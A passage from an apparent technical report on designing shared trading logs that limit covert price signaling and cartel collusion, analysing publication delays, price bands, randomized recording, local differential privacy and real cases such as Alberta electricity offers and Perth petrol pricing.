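Theory also gives some support for batching. Giles and Hajek (2002), in *An information-theoretic and game-theoretic study of timing channels*, modeled a game between a sender, who times packets to convey as much information as possible, and a jammer, who delays them to minimize what their timing conveys. When there was a limit on how long the jammer could hold a packet, it did well by releasing packets in batches at regular intervals, and the sender also did well by sending in regular batches. Giles (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Study of Timing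 Channels*, found that when the limit applied to the average delay instead, batches at random times worked well for the sender. In a log where sellers can choose the batch, an inspector should therefore watch how many entries each seller puts in each batch.

### How long a delay breaks a cartel

A delay of weeks works differently from a delay of hours, because it affects whether sellers can sustain high prices at all. In the earlier condition for collusion, rivals discovered a price cut after one period. Suppose they discover it after L periods. The seller that undercuts then earns πD for L periods before the others start competing:

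undercutting: πD + δπD + … + δᴸ⁻¹πD + δᴸπN + … = [(1 − δᴸ)πD + δᴸπN] / (1 − δ)

Keeping the high price is still worth πC / (1 − δ), so collusion requires:

δᴸ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πN)

With the earlier profits of 10, 16 and 6, the right-hand side is 0.6. If δ is 0.95, then δ⁹ is 0.630 and δ¹⁰ is 0.599, so collusion remains possible with a delay of up to nine weeks.

The left-hand side is today's value of a dollar that arrives after the delay. To break this cartel, the delay has to be so long that the dollar is worth less than 60 cents. How long that takes depends heavily on how much the sellers care about the future:

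| δ per week | Longest delay that still permits collusion |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 weeks |
| 0.90 | 4 weeks |
| 0.95 | 9 weeks |
| 0.99 | 50 weeks |
| 0.998 | 255 weeks |

The last row corresponds roughly to an interest rate of 10% a year. At that rate, sellers that expect to keep meeting in the same market could sustain collusion despite a delay of almost five years. A ten-week delay would deter only sellers that expect the market to change soon.

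The calculation also assumes that rivals learn of a price cut only from the log. B may notice within days that its customers have left, or a customer may mention A's new price. But lost sales are weaker evidence of a price cut than a published price, because weak demand also causes them. A delay would put the sellers closer to the position of Green and Porter's firms, which fight price wars when nobody has cheated.

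Delay weakens signaling because rivals read each entry later, though the entry can carry as many bits as before. With a four-week delay, B and C see A's proposal after four weeks, and A sees their assent four weeks after that. Sellers could still arrange an annual price increase at that pace, but they could not coordinate a response to this week's demand.

### What delay costs honest buyers

Delaying the log keeps information from honest buyers for as long as it keeps it from the cartel. If seller A stops delivering on time and the log has a ten-week delay, A can make 2,800 more deliveries at its usual rate before the first late one appears. Until then, each buyer knows only about its own late pallets. A new seller that delivers reliably also has to wait ten weeks before its record in the log can attract customers.

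The delay can also make it profitable to cheat buyers. Suppose a seller earns 10 a week by delivering reliably, 16 by cutting corners while buyers still trust it, and 6 once they find out. These are the same figures as in the cartel example, so the same condition applies. At a δ of 0.95, reliable delivery is worthwhile with a nine-week delay but not with a ten-week delay, which is also long enough to break the cartel.

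An operator can avoid part of this conflict by delaying only some fields. Baziliauskas and colleagues recommend deciding separately what to publish, to whom and when. Buyers most need to know whether the paper arrived on time, while a cartel most needs prices and quantities to catch a cheater. The operator could publish delivery outcomes daily and prices after ten weeks, and buyers could ask sellers directly for current prices. Rivals could still signal through the daily fields, so those fields need the strictest canonical form.

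Inspectors can receive the full log without delay. Baziliauskas and colleagues left disclosure to regulators out of their analysis because it clearly does not make coordination among sellers more likely.

### Alberta's timetable

In Alberta's electricity market, where sellers may have marked their anonymous offers, a few hours passed before a rival could react. Brown and colleagues worked through the timetable for one hour's offers:

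| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:00 a.m. | Deadline for setting prices for the hour from 5:00 to 6:00 |
| 5:00 to 6:00 | The offers were in force |
| About 6:10 | The operator published them without names |
| 7:00 | Deadline for changing prices for the hour from 9:00 to 10:00 |
| 9:00 | The earliest reply took effect |

A seller that undercut its rivals at 5:00 could therefore profit for four hours before a rival that relied on the list could punish it. Baziliauskas and colleagues had written that a rival could respond an hour earlier, but the list came out ten minutes too late for a company to change its prices for the hour from 8:00 to 9:00.

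Rivals did not always need the list, because another public report showed each power plant's output about a minute after the fact. If a company had priced a plant out of the market to support a high price and then secretly cut its offer, rivals could see the plant start up. Delaying only the list would have left that evidence public, so Baziliauskas and colleagues also suggested reducing the output report to information about outages.

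They noted in 2011 that most other electricity markets waited longer to publish offers. Australia published them with identities after one day, and New Zealand did so after two weeks. Texas published totals by zone after two weeks, and markets under US federal jurisdiction waited at least 30 days.

By the condition for collusion, even a 30-day delay would rarely be long enough to prevent it, since few companies value a dollar next month at less than 60 cents. A delay of that length probably does more to prevent signaling, because a signal about this evening's prices is useless tomorrow. Baziliauskas and colleagues point out that colluding companies may have to settle their terms again whenever conditions change, and demand and wind power change from hour to hour.

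### Price bands and totals

In 2013, Alberta's market monitor proposed a different remedy, replacing the individual offers with totals for fixed price bands. Baziliauskas and colleagues had earlier given the example of an offer at $726.23, which the operator could report as between $720 and $730, or between $700 and $800.

A $10 band contains 1,000 possible prices in cents, so publishing only the band hides about 10 bits, and a $100 band hides about 13.3. Rivals could no longer read a message like the one Baziliauskas and colleagues imagined, in which a seller uses the last two digits of $400.23 to ask other sellers to offer about $400 next time. A company could still signal by moving to another band, but it would usually have to change its price by several dollars.

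A company can signal by choosing a price just above or below the edge of a band. If it wants to charge about $730, it can choose between $729.99 and $730.00, which fall into different $10 bands, and send one bit at a cost of one cent. The operator could prevent this by shifting the edges by a random amount after offers close.

Reporting prices in bands would also have done little to stop companies from learning from anonymous prices. On the morning in September 2011 when the list showed no offers between $620 and $955.65, a report in $100 bands would still have shown none between $700 and $900. Companies could have raised their offers into that gap without recognizing who had made the other offers. Olmstead and colleagues' estimate of what the list cost consumers therefore does not show how much bands would have saved them.

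Nobody found out, because the companies and the operator resisted the change. *Historical Trading Report* (2014), a notice from Alberta's market monitor, the Market Surveillance Administrator, explains that the operator believed it had a legal duty to publish each offer. The monitor and the operator agreed to ask the province's regulator whether the law prevented the change. The list stayed in its original form until the regulator ended it, almost four years after the monitor's recommendation. An operator that may later want to coarsen or delay its log should reserve that power in the log's rules from the start.

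Totals can also hide choices in fields other than price. If the log publishes every entry, the reason codes for seller A's 14 late deliveries a week carry 14 bits. If it publishes only A's weekly total for each code, A can produce 15 different totals, from 0 to 14, which carry at most 3.9 bits. Grouping those totals into three ranges of five lowers the maximum to 1.6 bits.

Combining the totals of sellers A, B and C prevents a buyer from telling which seller was late. It hides less from the sellers, because B, for example, can subtract its own figures and learn the sum for A and C.

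### Limits on how often anyone can sign or revise

An operator can also limit the number of entries or revisions. In Alberta, companies could change their offers as often as they liked before the deadline. In Australia, as Baziliauskas and colleagues describe the rule, a supplier set ten prices per generating unit for the whole trading day. It could move quantities among those prices until shortly before delivery, but not change the prices. Signaling became more expensive because a price chosen as a signal might be a bad price for the rest of the day.

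The limit also reduces the number of messages. An Alberta company with seven blocks per plant could choose new cents for each block's price every hour, so the cents could carry up to 1,116 bits per plant per day. With one set of prices a day, they could have carried at most 47.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, limits how many signed summaries of its contents, called signed tree heads, a log may produce. The limit is meant to prevent a log's operator from signing a different tree head for each visitor and later recognizing visitors by the ones they hold. RFC 9162, the 2021 specification for the system's second version, requires each log to declare the maximum number it may produce in any period equal to its maximum merge delay, which is the longest the log may take to add a certificate it has accepted. The log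 must stay within that number, and when someone asks for its latest signed tree head, it must supply one no older than the maximum merge delay.

The specification lets each log set the number. If a log declared 24 for a delay of 24 hours, its choice of which of the 24 to show a visitor could carry at most 4.6 bits a day. The first version of the system, which most working logs have followed, has no such limit.

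A shared log for trading agents can be stricter, because it publishes at fixed times. The operator can sign one batch per window and give every reader the same batch. It can also accept one signed entry per delivery from each seller. If sellers need to correct mistakes, the operator can check each correction against the buyer's receipt and publish the corrections together once a month.

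## Randomized recording and the accuracy of reputations

In randomized recording, a log's operator deliberately adds random errors, delays or reordering before publishing entries. Random delays slow signaling through the timing of entries but don't end it, and random errors have a similar effect on signaling through their contents. But errors also make honest sellers harder to recognize, by at least as much as they weaken the signals.

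### Flipping a yes/no entry

Suppose the copier-paper log has a field for whether each delivery was on time. Before publishing an entry, the operator flips the answer with probability p. At p = 0.2, one answer in five is wrong. The operator announces p but not which answers it flipped.

A buyer can still learn about a seller from many entries, because the flips change its on-time rate in a predictable way:

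recorded rate = p + (1 − 2p) × true rate

At p = 0.2, a seller that is on time for 95% of deliveries has a recorded rate of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 77%, and one that is on time for 70% has a recorded rate of 62%. The buyer has to detect a difference of 15 percentage points instead of 25. *Locally Private Hypothesis Testing* (2018) treats the general problem the same way. The errors bring two hypotheses closer together by a known formula, and the reader then applies an ordinary statistical test.

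Suppose the buyer accepts a 5% chance of mistaking the good seller for the bad one, and the same chance of the opposite mistake. If r₁ and r₂ are the two recorded rates, the number of entries the buyer needs is about:

n = [1.645 × (√(r₁(1 − r₁)) + √(r₂(1 − r₂))) / (r₁ − r₂)]²

The factor 1.645 sets the chance of each mistake at 5%. At p = 0.2, the formula gives (1.645 × (0.421 + 0.485) / 0.15)², or about 99 entries.

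Seller A may use the same field to signal. The random flips lower the field's capacity from 1 bit per entry to:

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Multiplying the capacity by the number of entries the buyer needs gives the number of covert bits that can pass while the buyer establishes one reputation. The table is an original calculation from these standard formulas, not a published result.

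| Chance of a flip, p | Recorded on-time rates | Entries the buyer needs | Covert bits per entry | Covert bits in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% and 70% | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 77% and 62% | 99 | 0.28 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 68% and 58% | 250 | 0.12 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 59% and 54% | 1,060 | 0.03 | 31 |

At p = 0.4, each entry carries 97% less covert information than an accurate one, but the buyer needs about fifty times as many entries to tell the two sellers apart. By then, A could have sent two 13-bit price proposals.

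The formula for the number of entries is approximate, and it is least accurate in the first row. Without noise, an exact calculation gives 24 entries when the buyer trusts any seller that was late at most three times. The approximation improves with larger samples, so the other rows would change little.

### Why signals and reputations suffer alike

Flipping each answer with probability p multiplies every difference between recorded rates by 1 − 2p. At p = 0.4, differences shrink to a fifth of their true size. The number of entries needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many. Under heavy noise, the buyer in the example needs about 43 / (1 − 2p)² entries.

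The capacity follows the same square. When p is close to one half:

1 − H(p) ≈ (1 − 2p)² / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 × (1 − 2p)²

When we multiply the two expressions, the squares cancel and leave about 31 bits, however heavy the noise.

Reading a signal is much like the buyer's task, but easier for seller B. To send one bit, A can post "yes" every time or "no" every time, a difference of 100 percentage points, while the buyer is trying to detect a difference of 25 points. A difference four times as large takes about a sixteenth as many entries to detect. If A repeats its answer and B accepts the majority answer, B will misread the bit about 5% of the time after 7 entries at p = 0.2, 15 at p = 0.3 and 65 at p = 0.4.

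Adding noise hurts the buyer slightly more than it hurts the signaler, so the last column rises from 20 to 31. A reliable seller's record contains few late deliveries, so even a few false ones obscure the seller's reliability. This effect is much stronger when both sellers are good. Without noise, the buyer needs about 600 entries to tell a seller that is late once in a thousand deliveries from one that is late once in a hundred. If the operator flips 5% of answers, the buyer needs nearly 8,600. Each entry still carries 0.71 covert bits, so about 6,100 bits can pass while the buyer establishes the reputation, ten times as many as without noise.

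### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the flips are independent, that deliveries are too, and that A's rivals know both p and the code. It also assumes long codes, because A can approach capacity only by spreading each message over many entries in a way that lets rivals correct errors. At p = 0.4, a 13-bit proposal would take about 450 entries at full capacity. If A instead repeated each bit 65 times, the proposal would take 845 entries and have a 51% chance of arriving without an error.

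The capacity figures also leave out the effect of signaling on A's own record. The on-time field has only one true answer, so A can choose the answer only by delivering late or by lying. A seller that posts "yes" and "no" equally often would look very unreliable.

Suppose instead that A wants to keep its 95% record, so it signals only by choosing which one delivery in twenty is late. The information per entry is then H(r) − H(p), where r is A's recorded on-time rate:

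| Chance of a flip, p | Covert bits per entry | Covert bits while the buyer establishes a reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.286 | 5.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.056 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.023 | 5.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.006 | 5.9 |

A's concern for its record reduces the total from between 20 and 31 bits to about 6. Noise hardly changes the total at all.

### Noise compared with deleting a field

If reputations depend on a field, adding errors to it slows the formation of reputations as well as covert signaling. The operator could get a similar result by publishing fewer entries without adding errors.

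If reputations do not depend on a field, deleting it is better than randomizing it. Suppose the operator flips the optional remark in the copier-paper log with probability 0.4. At 40 deliveries a day, A can still send about 1.2 bits a day through the remark, enough for a price proposal in under two weeks. Deleting the remark stops this signaling and avoids the false statements that flipping puts in the log.

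### Local differential privacy

Researchers who collect sensitive data use the same flips, which statisticians call randomized response, to protect respondents. Formally, a method of adding noise satisfies ε-local differential privacy if changing the true answer changes the probability of any published answer by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

For a yes/no answer, the factor is (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.2 it is 4, so ε is 1.39. At p = 0.4 it is 1.5, so ε is 0.41.

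The definition implies that each entry can covertly carry at most ε nats, or about 1.44 × ε bits, whatever code the sellers use and however many values the field allows. This limit is very loose for yes/no fields. At p = 0.4 it is 0.58 bits, although the true capacity is 0.03 bits. But it also applies to fields with sixteen reason codes or long remarks, where the true capacity is harder to calculate.

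The same ε limits what honest readers can learn. Pensia, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Local Differential Privacy and Communication Constraints*, studied how many noisy records a reader needs to tell two distributions apart. When ε is at most 1, the number is proportional to:

1 / (ε² × d²)

For a yes/no field, d is the difference between the two true rates. Under heavy noise, ε is close to 2 × (1 − 2p), so this is the same square law as in the flip model.

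In this range, no other way of adding noise to each record reduces the number of records a reader needs by more than a constant factor, so an operator cannot avoid the tradeoff by designing a different kind of random error. The results also confirm that readers can tolerate less noise when failures are rare. With three or more possible values, Pensia and colleagues found cases where weakening the noise over a wide range barely reduces the number of records needed. In those cases, an operator that weakened the noise would give signalers more capacity with almost no benefit to honest readers.

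### Cartels that need to act quickly

Noise can stop signals that have to arrive quickly. Suppose A makes only three deliveries a day and wants to send B one bit by the evening. At p = 0.4, B would misread the bit 35% of the time even if A used all three entries. But with the same noise, a buyer would need almost a year of A's entries to tell whether A was a 95% or a 70% seller. Noise therefore helps only if buyers can wait much longer than the cartel. A larger seller with 40 deliveries a day could still send the bit in less than two days.

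Delaying publication would also stop urgent signals, without making the entries inaccurate.

### Publishing a score instead of entries

The tradeoff applies to noise on individual entries, and an operator can avoid much of the tradeoff by publishing only totals. To judge A's reliability, a buyer needs to know how many deliveries were on time, but not the order of on-time and late deliveries, which A's code depends on.

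With 280 deliveries a week, accurate yes/no entries can carry 280 bits, but a weekly total can carry only 8.1. If the operator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 15 deliveries to the total, it can carry at most about 2.5 bits. A seller that delivers on time 95% of the time would average 266 on-time deliveries a week, and one that does so 70% of the time would average 196, so after one week a buyer would confuse them less than 2% of the time. If the operator instead flipped each yes/no entry with probability 0.3, the entries could still carry about 33 bits, and the buyer would confuse the two sellers more often.

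Most of this gain comes from adding up the answers, not from the noise. The drawback is that buyers get information only once a week and cannot look up a particular delivery.

Combining the totals of several sellers does little to conceal each seller's figures in a small market. According to *Information exchange in cartels*, Japan's competition authority did not let the two titanium sponge producers exchange even aggregate figures, because either firm could have subtracted its own to work out the other's.

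### A separate noisy copy for each reader

An operator could also flip the answers separately for each reader. At p = 0.4, B and C would both read a given answer correctly 36% of the time and disagree 48% of the time. This could hinder sellers that need to be confident that all their rivals understood a message, as in the experiment by Harrington and colleagues.

But readers can remove the errors by comparing copies. With 65 copies of one entry at p = 0.4, the majority is right about 95% of the time. A cartel could register extra readers to collect them. Drawing new errors for each request has the same weakness, since a single reader can request the entry 65 times. If the operator knows which readers are sellers, it can hide the field from them and leave it accurate for buyers.

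Separate copies would also make honest readers disagree about who is reliable. Researchers have studied such disagreements in models of indirect reciprocity, where people help those with a good reputation to keep a good reputation themselves. Earlier work had identified eight rules for judging others, known as the leading eight, that keep cooperation stable when everyone shares the same information. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) found in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* that most of these rules fail when each person relies on private, noisy observations, and that the rest cannot sustain full cooperation.

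One error can lead to others. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that once two people disagree about someone's reputation, they also interpret that person's later interactions differently. In the copier-paper market, a buyer whose copy shows many late deliveries by A might refuse to deal with A. Readers whose copies show A as punctual might then think the buyer treated A unfairly.

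A single public record prevents these disagreements but not the errors themselves. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* found that people who allow for the likelihood of errors can sometimes restore cooperation that the errors would otherwise prevent, so the operator has a reason to announce p.

### How errors weaken the incentive to behave well

Even when everyone sees the same record, errors make good behavior less rewarding. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, analyzed a game in which one player can give up a payoff of c to give another a benefit b. The other players then judge the first player as good or bad, and the judgment is wrong with probability μ.

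When a player should help, helping leads to a good reputation with probability 1 − μ, and refusing leads to one with probability μ. Helping therefore improves the player's chances by 1 − 2μ. Under two of the leading eight rules, a good reputation is worth b in the long run, so helping pays if:

(1 − 2μ) × b > c, or b/c > 1 / (1 − 2μ)

Without errors, the benefit only has to exceed the cost. With an error rate of 0.2, it has to be at least 1.7 times the cost, and with 0.4, five times. Other errors, such as mistaking a refusal for help, raise the required benefit further. The same factor, 1 − 2μ, shrinks differences in the flip model. An operator that adds errors therefore makes unreliable sellers harder to identify and gives sellers less reason to be reliable.

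### Graded and coarse scores

Readers can limit the damage by judging sellers on more than their latest action. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) replaced "good" and "bad" with a score from −5 to 5. An observer added one to a player's score for each action it approved of and subtracted one for each action it disapproved of. Players counted as good if their score was at least zero, so one mistaken observation seldom changed how others treated them.

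In simulations where observers misread 10% of actions, three of the leading eight rules kept cooperation above 80%. Schmid and colleagues found that an intermediate number of reputation grades worked best. A scale with more grades protected honest players from errors, but it also let defectors keep a good reputation for longer.

Judging whole groups also reduces the number of errors. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* points out that one observation can set the reputation of an entire group, while individual reputations require an observation of each member, and each observation risks an error. But in a shared log, a group score would let an unreliable seller benefit from the good deliveries of other sellers in its group.

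The effect of errors also depends on how AI agents judge one another. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 older language models, including GPT-4o and Grok 2, to judge people in 43,200 fictional situations. They then simulated a population that adopted a model's judgments. More judgment errors generally led to less cooperation for all four models whose simulations they examined in detail.

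Llama 3.3 70B's judgments produced the most cooperation of the four when everyone shared the same reputations, but almost none when each person kept a private view. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgments produced only moderate cooperation, but it fell less when views were private. The simulation concerned people following AI advice, so it is only indirect evidence about trading agents. Still, it suggests that agents that cooperate well with one public log could stop cooperating if each received its own noisy copy.

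### When less information helps a cartel

Errors in prices or quantities can make a cartel harder to police and set off price wars when nobody has cheated. But they can also make some cartels more stable. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, identify three effects of giving colluding firms more information:

- They can detect cheating more easily.
- They can adapt their collusive prices to market conditions.
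- Each can choose a more profitable time and way to cheat.

The third effect can dominate when firms divide the market. Suppose A sells paper only to hospitals, B only to schools and C only to offices. If B sold to a hospital, A would notice the lost order without a log. A can also set its price for hospitals without knowing what schools pay. Detailed records of B's prices and sales would mainly help A see when schools were buying a lot of paper and were worth taking from B.

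Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that under conditions like these, firms with more precise information about one another have to be more patient to sustain the division. The conditions are restrictive, since every firm must always be able to detect a rival entering its market.

In another example, the precision of information affects both the detection of entry and each firm's knowledge of demand in its rival's market. Collusion is equally difficult with perfect information and with none, and easiest somewhere in between. In such a market, an operator that added a little noise to an accurate log would help the cartel.

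A standard result in the opposite direction is that more precise records can never hurt a cartel if demand and costs are known and all firms see the same records and act only on those. The firms could always agree to ignore the extra detail. A log with one noisy version for everyone is closer to this case, though sellers also privately know their own sales. Giving each reader a separate copy is closer to the case where noise can help the cartel.

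Some real cartels have chosen to share only totals instead of each firm's figures. In Italy, members of a cartel in isostatic graphite, an industrial material, passed around a calculator into which each firm secretly entered its sales, so members saw only the total. A European cartel in copper plumbing tubes at first exchanged each company's figures, but from 1998 it used a statistical bureau that returned only totals. Both cartels divided up markets or customers. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge other explanations, such as that firms may share figures more willingly if rivals see only the sum. Across the cartels they reviewed, the link between dividing markets and sharing only coarse information was not statistically significant.

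*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, describes a bidding ring that, when it worried about cheating, kept the winning bid secret from the designated losers. Members who did not know the bid could not be sure of undercutting it, so cheating became less attractive.

An intermediary can also withhold information on a cartel's behalf. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, model an intermediary that observes demand and wants to maximize the firms' collusive profit. In their basic model, it reports the exact level of demand when demand is low, but when demand is high it reports only that demand is above a threshold. Firms are most tempted to undercut during a boom, and the vague report keeps them from knowing how large the boom is. Collusive prices are then higher at every level of demand than if the firms could observe demand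 themselves. An operator that sellers own or pay might therefore have a reason to be vague in the fields that would tempt those sellers to compete.

### Checking the operator's errors

Readers of a randomized log have to trust that the operator's errors are random. Seller A knows which of its deliveries were on time, so it can tell which answers the operator flipped. An operator that chose the flips deliberately could use them to send messages to A. At p = 0.2, these choices can carry up to 0.72 bits per entry, more than twice the 0.28 bits that sellers can still send through the noise.

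The operator could also favor a seller by flipping its late deliveries and leaving its punctual ones alone. Other sellers could not easily detect this, because they can check only their own entries, and even there they can test the number of flips but not the reason for each one. In 1,000 entries at p = 0.2, a seller should find about 200 flips, usually between 175 and 225. An operator could pass this test by choosing any 200 entries to flip.

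Using a public random seed, as an operator can when it sorts a batch of entries, would not work by itself. If readers could repeat the calculation, they could also reverse every flip. The operator could instead combine the seed with a secret key:

1. The operator gives an inspector the key and publishes a hash of it, so that it cannot change the key later.
2. It closes the batch and publishes a hash of the accurate entries.
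3. A public randomness beacon issues the seed.
4. The operator uses the key and the seed together to decide which answers to flip.
5. The inspector repeats the calculation using the accurate entries.

Neither the operator nor the sellers can choose which answers are flipped, because they must fix the key and the entries before the seed exists. The operator must also publish the results under its own signature, because flipping an answer invalidates A's signature.

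The operator could still secretly give A the key under this procedure. A could then remove all the errors and read its rivals' entries as accurately as before, while honest buyers would still see the noisy version. Readers could not detect the leak from the published log. If the field were deleted instead, any reader could confirm that it was missing.

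## Prices as messages when every other field is closed

An operator can delete the remark from the copier-paper log and control the reason codes, timing, and order of entries, but buyers still want to see prices. Seller A sets its own price and its rivals can read it, so A can send them a message by changing that price. Unlike a choice between two true reason codes, a price change affects A's sales, so sending the message may reduce A's profit.

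### Signaling through actions that affect profit

Economists often assume that sending a message doesn't lower the sender's payoff. Gossner, Hernández and Neyman (2006), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources*, studied repeated games in which it can. Wittur (2018), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, explains that the informed player in the 2006 model passes on what it knows through its own actions, which also affect both players' payoffs.

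*Coordination using Implicit Communication* (Cuff and Zhao, 2011) describes a simple game of this kind. Two teammates guess a series of coin flips and score a point whenever both are right. The first player knows every flip in advance, and the second knows none. They can agree on a plan before the game, but after that they can communicate only through their guesses.

If the first player always guesses right, the second learns nothing about the next flip, and the pair scores half the time. The first player could instead use every other guess to show the second what the next flip will be. The pair would then score in every round that follows a hint and in a quarter of the hint rounds, or 62.5% of the time overall. Under the best possible plan, the pair scores about 81% of the time, and the first player deliberately guesses wrong in about one round in eight.

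Cuff and Zhao give the general limit:

H(A|X,B) ≥ I(X;B)

Here X is the flip, and A and B are the first and second players' guesses. The left-hand side is the freedom in the first player's guess, meaning the uncertainty left in it once X and B are known. The right-hand side is how much information the second player's guess gives about the flip. If the first player is always right, the freedom is zero, so the second player can only guess at random. Under the best plan, both sides are about 0.45 bits.

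The best score is the same if the second player never sees the flips, only the first player's guesses. Similarly, seller B might be able to read a message in seller A's prices without knowing A's costs.

If A's costs and demand fully determined its price, the price could carry no other message. To send one, A has to charge a different price than it otherwise would. In *Coordination in Distributed Networks via Coded Actions with Application to Power Control* (2015), Larrousse, Lasaulce and Bloch extend the limit to players who see each other's actions imperfectly, as rivals would if the log published only rounded prices. They contrast signaling through actions with a dedicated channel, which players can use without affecting their payoffs, much as A could use a reason code it chose freely.

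The players in these games share a payoff and have no reason to mislead each other. Rival sellers do have a reason to mislead each other, so they would probably communicate less than the limit allows.

### What a price signal costs

Suppose the three paper sellers are competing, with the weekly profits used earlier: 6 each, in thousands of dollars, or 10 each if all of them charged $430 a pallet. A raises its price to $430 on its own, sells nothing for a week, and hopes that B and C will follow the next Monday. With δ at 0.9, A's choices are worth:

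| A's choice | Profit this week | Profit in each later week | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep competing | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Raise its price alone, and rivals follow | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Raise its price alone for a week, and rivals ignore it | 0 | 6 | 54 |
| Signal in a reason code, so that all three raise prices together | 10 | 10 | 100 |

A gains 30 if it raises its price and its rivals follow, and loses 6 if they don't, so a raise is worth trying if the chance that they follow is above one in six. A would still gain overall if it charged $430 alone for four weeks before B and C followed. Signaling through the reason code would be even better for A, because it would lose no sales and the higher profits would start a week sooner.

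If A raises its prices first, it loses customers to B and C while they wait, so each seller would prefer that another went first. A can lose fewer customers by raising the price of only one item, but its rivals may then not realize that it wants to raise its other prices too.

Signaling through prices can cost much less if the sellers already share a convention, because a seller's profit often changes little when its price is slightly above or below the most profitable one. Suppose that a $10 error in either direction costs A 1% of its profit, and that the loss grows with the square of the error. A can make a whole-dollar price end in any digit by moving it at most $5, which costs 0.085% of its profit on average, or about $5 a week. Each digit carries 3.3 bits, so four such prices can carry a 13-bit proposal. This would fail if all buyers switched to whichever seller was a dollar cheaper.

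### One price a day in Perth

Gasoline stations in Perth, Australia, use something close to a log with only a price field. Under Fuelwatch, a state program that started on January 3, 2001, each retailer has to submit the next day's price for every station by 2 p.m. The government publishes the prices from 2:30 p.m., and each station has to charge its submitted price for 24 hours from 6 a.m. Retailers set each day's prices without seeing their rivals' prices for that day, but they can see every earlier price.

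*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) analyzed 1.6 million gasoline prices from 2001 to 2015. Prices rose every week or so, by about 11 Australian cents per liter on average, and then fell a little each day. From 2009, BP, the largest retailer with about 22% of stations, led the others to raise prices on the same weekday and cut them by the same amount each day.

| Date | What happened |
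|---|---|
| April to July 2009 | BP raised its prices on Wednesdays, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. BP also tried daily cuts of exactly 2 cents. |
| August to November 2009 | Caltex switched to Fridays, and the other rivals followed. BP stayed with Wednesdays, so for two days a week its prices were 10% to 15% higher than theirs. |
| December 2009 to February 2010 | BP switched to Fridays too, and the weekly pattern broke down. |
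| March 2010 | BP skipped its Wednesday increase once and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday. The next week, Caltex, Coles and Woolworths raised theirs on Thursday, and BP went back to leading on Wednesdays with some of its stations. |
| About ten weeks later | BP skipped Wednesday again. Caltex raised its prices on Thursday, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday. |
| From 2011 | BP skipped Wednesday five more times. On the first two occasions, Coles and Woolworths raised their prices on Thursday without a lead. |
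| August 2012 | BP stopped leading on Wednesdays, and the Thursday increases continued. |

Byrne and de Roos interpret the later skipped Wednesdays as tests of whether the other retailers still needed a lead. Neither changes in wholesale costs nor recent success in coordinating prices predicted when the skips happened.

The Wednesday increases also showed rivals how much to charge. From March 2010 to August 2012, each large rival's typical Thursday price exactly matched the typical Wednesday price at BP's leading stations in at least 90% of weeks. BP used this matching to raise its Wednesday margin over the wholesale price from 14.2 to 17 cents. Because the retailers had settled on cuts of 2 cents a day, a higher price on Thursday meant a higher price for the rest of the week.

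BP also made the signal cheaper over time. In April 2009 it led price increases with all its stations, but by January 2011 it used only 12 to 16 of them, and by 2012 usually ten or fewer. From 2011 it changed the leading stations every four weeks, which may have kept any one of them from getting a reputation for being expensive.

The average margin across the market rose from 4.85 cents per liter before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterward. Margins were also rising in other Australian cities, but Byrne and de Roos estimate that Perth's rose 1.00 to 3.49 cents more, depending on the comparison period.

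After BP stopped leading, the large retailers still set 91% of their Thursday prices within 2 cents of the typical price. A station that had charged 2 cents more than the typical price on Thursday usually cut its price by 4 cents on Friday to return to it. Margins kept growing at about the same rate. Byrne and de Roos could not rule out phone calls or other direct contact between the companies, but they think the slow and uneven way the rivals changed their behavior is consistent with BP communicating through prices.

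### Bargaining over hours in Melbourne

UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports on Byrne's study of Melbourne's petrol market from 2007 to 2013. Retailers there could change their prices at any time of day, and six large ones used a private platform to watch one another's prices at every station in near real time. BP and Coles led price increases and let Woolworths win some of their customers by waiting a few hours before following. When Woolworths waited too long, the leaders let prices collapse, in one case to below the wholesale cost for four weeks.

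The dispute led to 18 months of instability, during which shoppers could save a lot by comparing prices. The retailers took about five years to settle on a stable arrangement, in which a few stations raised their prices first and waited for rivals to match them. Margins rose by about 30% over the period. A seminar abstract for the study, the University of Chicago's *Negotiating Coordination* (2026), describes these price changes as offers and counteroffers over how to share the profits.

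Byrne told the workshop that Perth's retailers had reached their new arrangement faster and more smoothly because the rule of one price a day meant they did not have to negotiate what time to change prices. A comparison of two cities cannot settle this, but it is a warning for operators that limit how often sellers can change their prices. The limit removes some messages but makes the remaining ones easier to interpret.

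### An offer in two opening bids

In 1999, two bidders in a German government auction of ten blocks of radio spectrum appear to have divided the market in two rounds. Sellers signaling through a log may need months to establish a pattern. Each new bid on a block had to be at least 10% higher than the last. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) reports that Mannesmann, a telephone company, opened by bidding 18.18 million deutschmarks per megahertz for each of blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million for each of blocks 6 to 10.

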